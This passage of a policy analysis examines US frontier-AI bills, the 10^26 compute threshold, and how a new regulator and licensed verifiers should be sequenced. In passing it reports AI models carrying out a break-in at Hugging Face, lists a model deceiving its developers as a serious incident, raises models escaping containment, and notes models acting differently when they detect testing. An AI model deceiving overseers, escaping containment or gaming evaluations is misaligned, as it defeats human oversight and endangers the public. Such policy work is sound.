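Obernolte and Trahan changed other definitions easily enough. The June draft's definition of a frontier developer required more than $50 million in revenue, but the July bill applies that test only to "large" developers. The bill also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident, and added a model deceiving its developers to the list of serious incidents. They made these changes in about seven weeks, so the drafting process cannot explain why the threshold stayed the same.

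Politics may better explain why legislators chose a high threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. A high threshold covers few models, which suits a modest law, so legislators might have chosen one even without an earlier number to copy.

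### Who can change the number

The texts differ more in how officials can update the threshold than in the threshold itself.

| Text | Threshold | Who can change it | Direction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | Up or down | Regularly |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, advised by the state's technology department | Up or down | Every year from 2027 |
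| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | 10^26 | Congress, advised by CAISI's director | Up or down | Every year, starting by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | 10^26 | An under secretary of commerce | Up only | At least every two years |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | Up or down | When needed |

New York's law lets officials write rules to apply it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but that kind of power does not normally let them change a number in the law itself. California depends on advice from its technology department, which once reported that state agencies had no high-risk automated systems.

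The EU presumes that a model above its 10^25 threshold poses large-scale risks, but the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, training data and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm in the EU, provided the AI Office has people who can recognise a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

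Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act is the most restrictive clause. It requires the under secretary to set the threshold to cover models that pose catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the under secretary may only "increase" the threshold, and each review must determine "whether an increase is warranted".

Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more companies exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if their models are harmless. Under the bill, the official could raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. Faster hardware had repeatedly made the old export-control threshold for supercomputers outdated, and the drafters may have expected that to happen again.

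They may also have wanted to reassure companies. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That promise is harder to break if officials cannot lower the threshold. The fixed cost test in SB 1047 probably had a similar purpose.

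Congress could lower the number itself, but it acts slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A developer can then match a given model one year later with a sixth of the computation. If a capability takes 10^26 operations at the start, after *t* years it takes

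10^26 / 6^*t*.

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. On this estimate, a model that would only just have reached the threshold in October 2023 would need less than 0.5 per cent as many operations by late 2026.

At a sixfold fall each year, the computation required falls tenfold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about fifteen months. Cutting the American threshold to the EU's 10^25 would therefore offset only fifteen months of progress, and more than three years have passed since Biden's order. Even an official free to lower the threshold would struggle to keep up by reviewing it every two years, because the computation required would fall by a factor of 36 between reviews.

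The real decline may be uneven. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer with little computing power may therefore fall short of what the formula predicts.

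The formula also doesn't measure danger. Officials chose 10^26 because it exceeded the compute used to train any model at the time, and nobody had shown that a model trained with that much would be dangerous. If people can live safely with the capabilities such a model would have had, the law need not lower the threshold when those capabilities take less compute to reach. It is a bigger problem if the most capable models of 2026 fall below the threshold.

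### Frontier models below the threshold

Some early definitions are apparently already fixed. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The FRONTIER Act also counts those stages, so these models would fall outside the bill under its own method. A commenter in the discussion pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26.

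If so, the FRONTIER Act would cover Anthropic but not all of its leading models. A company would become a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold. A large frontier developer would then have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of its compliance, and apply the framework to each of its frontier models. It would not have to apply the framework to a very capable Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

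Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said that the 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). OpenAI's models carried out the break-in, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use, so OpenAI needs to confirm his claim about the break-in.

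Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has asked for 10^25. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the lower threshold only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

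Within a year of the early rule taking effect, Anthropic, a leading firm, wants a stricter version. Other companies may still defend the number, and Anthropic, which already publishes safety reports, would have less to change than a company that does not.

### Why legislators count operations

Before starting a training run, developers can calculate how much computation it will use. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. The chips then perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations per second and reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. The company therefore knows on the first day that a five-month run will bring it under the law, but it cannot know what the finished model will be able to do until it tests the model.

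The threshold also spares small developers, because that run would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the June draft on these grounds, contrasting it with a California law on training data that applies to developers of every size. The draft would concentrate reporting on the frontier and exempt start-ups and open-source developers.

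A run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $14 million in the same example, which many start-ups could afford. That is a good reason to pair a lower threshold with a test of revenue or spending, as Anthropic proposes. But the FRONTIER Act already limits its framework and audit duties to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Lowering the compute threshold would mostly add models from the same few companies, so protecting start-ups is a weak reason to forbid it.

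Outsiders find computation much harder to measure. The LessWrong commenter guessed that one generation of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, then cut the estimate to about a quarter of that after Anthropic's statement. A regulator has to rely on the developer's figure unless it can inspect the records.

No other measure is clearly ready to replace computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, but wrote that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. One is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

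The known alternative to the FRONTIER Act's clause would still count computing operations but offer a better way to update the rule. Legislators could let officials lower the threshold, or give them a power like the EU's to designate models that fall below it.

### Definitions that changed quickly

The European Union's AI Act counts against the idea that early AI definitions are hard to change. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by their use and had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments added some in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament wrote its own rules in June 2023, and negotiators agreed that December on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, although France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation.

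China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. The term covered software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The rules required companies to label synthetic content and tell users about it. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how ChatGPT soon made both the rules and their terminology look outdated. In May 2023, the regulator adopted new measures that used the common term "generative AI", and they took effect on 15 August.

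Neuillé treats this as a warning about regulating too early. It also shows a quick repair, because less than nine months separated the first rules from the start of the second. The Chinese regulator kept the deep synthesis rules in force, and the new measures relied on them for labelling, which is another case of layering.

Neither case is much evidence about a threshold that has been in American law for years. The EU changed a draft before any company had to comply with it. The Chinese regulator wrote both sets of rules without needing a legislature's consent. Companies had only a few months to adapt to the first set. Both governments also acted after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious to the public. A model just below a compute threshold attracts no such attention unless its developer discloses its training compute.

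### Copied or locked in

The 10^26 threshold has persisted so far, but it is not fixed. Nobody has seriously tried to change it and failed, and the three state laws are too recent for companies to have built much around the exact number. Legislators who wanted consistent rules had good reason to copy one another, since developers would otherwise have to track several definitions.

The government can also act without a definition when it is worried enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Congress had not passed a law defining a frontier model. The group, which campaigns for stronger rules, calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

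A federal law could make the threshold harder to change. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which would have stopped California or New York from trying a lower threshold. Companies are asking for this uniformity before the details are worked out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* analyzed OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found that the framework set out federal control over state laws far more fully than it defined thresholds or methods of measurement.

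If Congress overrode the state laws and also passed a clause like section 3(f), a threshold that began as a stopgap could move in only one direction without another act of Congress. California's technology department must give the legislature its first advice on the definition by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the department to consider the thresholds in federal law, so a federal threshold of 10^26 would give the state a reason to keep its own.

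## Sequencing rules for AI evaluators

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so Congress could let officials lower its compute threshold by changing a few words. Such changes get harder once companies have arranged their work around a law. The histories of older regulators suggest six rules about what to build first, and published authors support two of them. Winter and Bullock, like Casper and colleagues, want governments to gain information powers early. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) want a new evaluator to present its early findings as provisional. The other four are inferences from the cases, though parts of them resemble published proposals.

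### Reports and access before approval

The law should first let a regulator demand reports, read companies' records and test their models. The power to approve or refuse each release should come later, once the regulator has staff who can judge the results. Coal mining offers the best historical support. Deaths seem to have fallen after 1941, when federal inspectors could enter mines but not close them. This order may also be the easiest to pass. CSIS found that modest state AI laws had succeeded, and those laws mostly require companies to publish and report information.

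The drawback is that a regulator may find a danger it has no power to stop. Mine inspectors waited eleven years for the power to order miners out. A temporary emergency power can cover the worst cases, because officials then only have to recognise an emergency, not judge every release.

The rule fails if the regulator never gets the stronger powers, or if reports pile up unread. Legislators can at least make a backlog visible, for example by requiring the regulator to answer every report of a serious incident within 30 days and to publish the number of late answers.

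### Definitions that expire

A law should name the danger it addresses and leave thresholds and technical tests to rules that officials can tighten or loosen. Each rule should have a sunset clause, which ends it automatically after a few years unless officials renew it and give reasons.

Winter and Bullock already argue that agencies should define terms such as "frontier model". The expiry date is an inference from US export controls on supercomputers. Officials could change the threshold, but they did not have to check whether they were still counting the right thing.

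Renewal takes staff time and gives lobbyists a regular opportunity. Companies also need notice of a change, and the notice period makes a number out of date before it applies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls during that wait by a factor of

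6^(180/365) ≈ 2.4.

An official targeting a particular capability should therefore set the threshold at about 40% of the computation needed to achieve that capability on the day of publication.

The worst failure is a definition that lapses because nobody had time to renew it. The EPA's power to collect fees from chemical companies nearly expired this way in September 2026. A law can reduce the risk by stating what happens if officials do nothing. For example, it could apply a lower threshold to reporting duties only, which would give companies a reason to want a proper decision.

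Expiry dates are safer on definitions that an agency can renew than on the duties themselves. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that two main sections of the June draft, which borrowed heavily from state laws on frontier models, would have expired after three years. Only Congress could have renewed them, and Congress passes few laws.

### A public test of capacity, and a fixed date

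A legislature can grant a strong power now but delay its start until the regulator passes a published test of its technical capacity. This is an inference from two opposite failures. The FDA was assigned to review thousands of devices without the staff to do it, while federal mining officials had decades of expertise before they could issue any orders.

If the regulator could gain the power only by passing a test, opponents could block it by withholding the money the regulator needs to pass. The law therefore also needs to set a date when the power starts even if the regulator has not yet passed. Opponents could then delay the power beyond that date only by passing another law.

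Testing what the office can find would be better than counting its staff, which is easy but a poor test because managers can overrule good engineers or give them the wrong work. For example, outside researchers could plant ten faults in a model and its safety records, and the office would pass if it found at least eight. An office with a 50% chance of finding each fault would pass only about 5% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would pass about 93% of the time.

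An office that isn't ready by the fixed date may receive a power it can't use well, as the FDA did. If companies can release models freely while the office is short of staff, they gain from keeping it understaffed. If they have to wait for its decision, delay hurts them, so they have reason to support its budget. But an office funded by industry fees may feel pressure to approve too quickly, because the fees can come with conditions, as the FDA's came with targets for speed.

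Politicians can also postpone the date, as Congress did with the car emission standards, but companies have to keep preparing if each postponement sets a new date.

### An end date for old models

When a new rule exempts models already in use, the exemption should end on a stated date. This too is an inference. American exemptions for old power plants and chemicals lasted for decades because nobody had set an end date, whereas Sweden let existing computer files stay under its old rules for only three years.

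Many AI models need no such end date because developers replace them quickly, as drivers replace cars. Models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are more like chemicals because copies of the weights never wear out. An end date could bind the developer and the companies that offer the model as a service, but it would do little about a copy on a private computer.

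Checking old models takes staff away from new ones, and an unrealistic deadline will slip, as the one for food additives did. Regulators could set earlier deadlines for the most capable and widely used models and later ones for the rest.

### Public staff who can check private verifiers

Ball proposes licensing private overseers, but Winter and Bullock warn that this works only if officials can tell a good overseer from a bad one. A government should therefore issue licences only when its own staff can repeat part of an overseer's work and recognise mistakes in it.

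The FAA's experience with company staff who certify aircraft supports this. A licensed verifier should be more independent than Boeing's own employees were, but in both cases a government that lacks expertise sees only the paperwork. Government staff would need to repeat only some of the assessments. A scheme limited to the largest developers might produce ten or twenty a year, and a small team could redo two or three of them thoroughly.

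Waiting has a drawback, because groups such as METR can already do work that most governments cannot. DLA Piper mentions one cautious approach, a Virginia law on licensed verifiers that imposes no requirements.

The government's check on verifiers could fail even with good staff. If the government hires mainly from the verifiers, both will probably use the same methods and miss the same dangers. Verifiers also need customers, and Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them.

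### Provisional findings

Nguyen and colleagues call their version of the last rule "sequence honestly". They argue that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, which then can't be used to distinguish them, and evaluators often publish results without stating how uncertain they are. Certifying a model on one day also means little if the developer keeps changing it. They propose that a new body certify how a developer works and how it continuously monitors its models. The body would admit that early evaluations warrant only provisional confidence, and revise its methods as the science improves.

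Simple statistics support some of this modesty. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeeds. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of no successes would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The test is therefore weak evidence against rates below 3%, and such a rate could still produce thousands of successes in a few hundred thousand similar attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, which is doubtful when a model picks up signs that it is being tested.

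An evaluator can also change its mind more easily if it labels its results provisional and gives them an end date. Without these limits, results can become lasting precedents, as the FDA's device clearances did.

Companies and the public will get less reassurance for their money, though. Certifying processes can also miss a dangerous product. Boeing and the FAA followed their processes with the 737 MAX, and the plane was still dangerous. Evaluators therefore have to do some direct testing of models as well as review processes.

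### What the FRONTIER Act asks for in 180 days

The bill Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would give most of its work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. All developers above the compute threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also need a yearly audit and a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge both whether the framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it.

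The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists three sets of rules due within 180 days of enactment. Each needs different expertise:

- Minimum requirements for safety frameworks would cover matters such as risk thresholds, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents. Their authors need to understand model testing and computer security, and to know what developers already do.
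- Licensing rules for verifiers would cover independence, funding, methods and the handling of secret reports. Lawyers and auditors can write much of this, but the office also needs scientists who can tell whether a proposed test measures what it is meant to.
- Criteria for modified models would determine when a developer must publish a new report. Engineers have to explain how much a model's abilities can change when the developer adds a tool, allows customers to retrain it or releases its weights.

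The office must also open two confidential reporting channels in the same period, one for incidents and one for developers' assessments of catastrophic risk.

The third set of rules is more important than it looks because of older models. A developer's safety framework must cover all of its frontier models, but the developer must publish a report only for new or substantially modified ones. Older models are therefore exempt from reporting until they are substantially modified, and the bill sets no end date for this exemption. The definition of "modification" was also a weak point in the EPA's exemption for old power plants.

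### An office in one line

The July bill does little to set up the new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the position of under secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget and no special pay for technical staff. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of their register. The June draft, by contrast, authorised $100 million a year for three years, let the government pay experts above its normal scale, and gave most of these duties to CAISI, the existing model-testing body. It would also have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, whereas the July bill does not mention CAISI.

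Congress may be dealing with capacity in another bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a committee approved an Obernolte bill that would put the AI standards centre into law and authorise money for it. A version of that text from the House Science Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Department 60 days to set up the centre, but under a different under secretary. Congress could therefore pass either the powers or the capacity alone, or create two offices that compete for the same few experts.

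Even a well-funded office would struggle to meet the 180-day deadline. The bill requires the usual procedure for federal rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues the final version. If the secretary takes 45 days to appoint the under secretary, the public gets 60 days to comment, and the office needs 30 days to consider the comments, only 45 days remain to hire a team and write all three drafts.

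The EPA met a similar deadline in 1971 because it had inherited scientific reviews. NHTSA met its first deadline mostly by making existing industry practice mandatory, which seems more likely here. The bill already requires developers to explain how they incorporate widely accepted industry approaches. Adopting industry practice might produce decent first rules, since the leading companies have published frameworks, but those companies would largely have written the rules they must follow.

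### A licence that depends on current methods

To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how its methods will keep up with changes in AI. The bill would also require the under secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier (an "IVO" in the bill) on certain findings, including that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for checking that a developer has dealt with catastrophic risk. The FDA had no comparable duty to withdraw old device clearances when better designs appeared, so this is a serious attempt to prevent entrenchment.

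The clause works only if officials know when a method has become obsolete. To know that, they would need to follow the research closely and try newer methods themselves. But the bill gives officials a right to the verifiers' reports and supporting materials, while only the verifiers get access to the developers' systems and staff. The under secretary can order another assessment to check a finding, but a verifier would carry it out.

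Officials might also hesitate to use the clause. If every verifier relied on the same outdated method, the law would require the under secretary to revoke every licence, leaving no one to do assessments. The courts would do little to discipline verifiers, because a verifier that was licensed at the time of its assessment would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The government's own checks therefore matter more than they would in an ordinary audit market.

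The standard is also hard to apply. Verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the probability of disaster is below 2%. An honest expert might put that probability anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, and so could defend either passing or failing the model. A similar weighing helped to defeat the EPA's first asbestos ban, although the science of asbestos was far more settled than that of AI risk.

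Companies' duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the under secretary licenses the first one able to take on work. This is a capacity test of a kind, because companies need not hire verifiers before any exist. But the bill sets no final date, so an under secretary who never licensed a verifier could prevent the duty from starting. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number and independence of verifiers, which might embarrass a slow official but would not trigger the duty.

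### The timetable rearranged

Applied to the bill, the six rules would change the order more than the content.

| Step | FRONTIER Act | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Money and hiring powers | None | In the same law, from enactment |
| State laws on frontier models | Barred from enactment | Each ends when the federal duty that replaces it begins |
| Emergency orders | From enactment | From enactment |
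| Government access to models | None | From enactment |
| Incident reporting channel | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Criteria for modified models | Within 180 days | Interim version within 180 days, expiring a year later |
| Reports on models already in use | Only after a substantial modification | Within two years |
| Published safety frameworks | After one year | After 180 days |
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Within 180 days | After 18 months, renewable every two years |
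| Licences for verifiers | Once rules exist, due within 180 days | When public staff pass a capacity test |
| Duty to hire a verifier | One year after the first suitable licence | When licences are available, or after three years at the latest |
| Compute threshold | Officials can only raise it | Officials can move it either way, and it expires unless renewed |

Companies would publish their safety frameworks before the government set minimum requirements, so that the regulator's new staff could compare the frameworks with incident reports before writing lasting rules. Requiring publication earlier would add little work for companies already covered by state laws. It would also narrow a gap in the bill, which bars states from imposing new duties on developers in this area as soon as it passes. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If courts read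 it that way, large developers could go up to a year with no law requiring a safety framework.

The power to issue emergency orders stays at the start of the sequence because the orders expire. The secretary of commerce could halt a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The secretary would not need the under secretary's agreement or, for the first 45 days, a technical assessment. The government would therefore have its strongest power on the first day, before it had any of the staff the bill calls for. If CAISI had a right to test models, it could at least advise the secretary.

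Two of the rules conflict at the end of the third year. The duty to hire a verifier would start on the fixed date, even if public staff still could not check the verifiers' work. One-year provisional licences are probably the best compromise, because they keep the date credible and force the government to reconsider within a year. However, repeated renewal could make them permanent in effect.

The rearranged timetable would be slower. Under the bill, if the under secretary licensed a verifier on day 180, the duty to hire one would begin on day 545, about 18 months after enactment. The rearranged timetable could take twice as long. Someone who expects very dangerous models within two years might reasonably prefer the bill's order and accept poor early assessments. Rearranging the timetable would also cost more, and Congress may have left the money out to make the bill easier to pass.

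### Revisions and prospects

Supporters and critics have mostly discussed the changes to the bill between June and July. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, welcomed the narrower limits on state laws and the strong auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that those limits now have no end date. It also dislikes letting developers decide whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it, but approves of letting the government stop a release.

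The break-in at Hugging Face prompted another proposed change. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add provisions on containing models. He was pressing for a September markup, in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. A duty to contain models would be harder to apply than a duty to report escapes, because officials would have to judge, before anything goes wrong, whether a test environment is secure enough.

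The bill has six sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. It went to two House committees on 23 July, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one. That would delay the law, but it would also give them a chance to restore the funding and let the threshold move up or down.

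### A standards body paid for by industry

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different sequence on 14 July, nine days before Obernolte introduced the bill. According to Nguyen and colleagues, he called for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that oversees those firms under the supervision of a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent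 had helped to develop.

This plan builds capacity first and adds a strong power later. It would avoid the FRONTIER Act's lack of funding, and a private body could pay experts more than the civil service does. But somebody has to decide when the process has "proved itself". If the companies that fund the body help make that decision, they can keep the scheme voluntary by never agreeing that it has. A published test and a final date would prevent that.

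Nguyen and colleagues have no objection to the FINRA model as such, but think that five questions will decide whether it works:

- Independence: can a body judge the companies that fund it? FINRA gives public governors a majority on its board, but critics worry that their interests can drift towards the industry's.
- National security: who handles findings that would help an attacker? A body with early access to every leading model would itself be a valuable target for spies.
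- Legitimacy: would allied governments accept an American industry-funded body as an arbiter of international standards, and would the public trust it if it ignored jobs, privacy and inequality?
- Access and talent: can the body see what it needs to? Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and employ many of the people able to do the tests.
- Measurement: what would a passing result mean while the science is immature?

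They would assign writing standards, building testing tools and evaluating models to separate bodies before any of them starts work. AI companies could pay for the shared tools, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Agreements would combine several years of funding with access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Before there are any secret findings, they would also decide who may see them, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

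Private evaluators' current contracts are weak because a company can decline to renew them. Tying money to access is a good remedy, and it would protect an evaluator for the length of the agreement. But a company unhappy with the evaluator's results could still leave when the agreement ended, unless the law had made participation compulsory by then.

FINRA is also an imperfect precedent, because it is overseen by a public regulator with its own legal powers and expert staff. The Hassabis plan would need a similar public overseer, and the FRONTIER Act's new under secretary could fill that role only with a budget and engineers. The White House could help set up a voluntary body without Congress. Making that body's tests a lasting condition of release would probably take a law, so the plan depends on Congress acting later, after companies have had more time to decide whether they want such a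 law.
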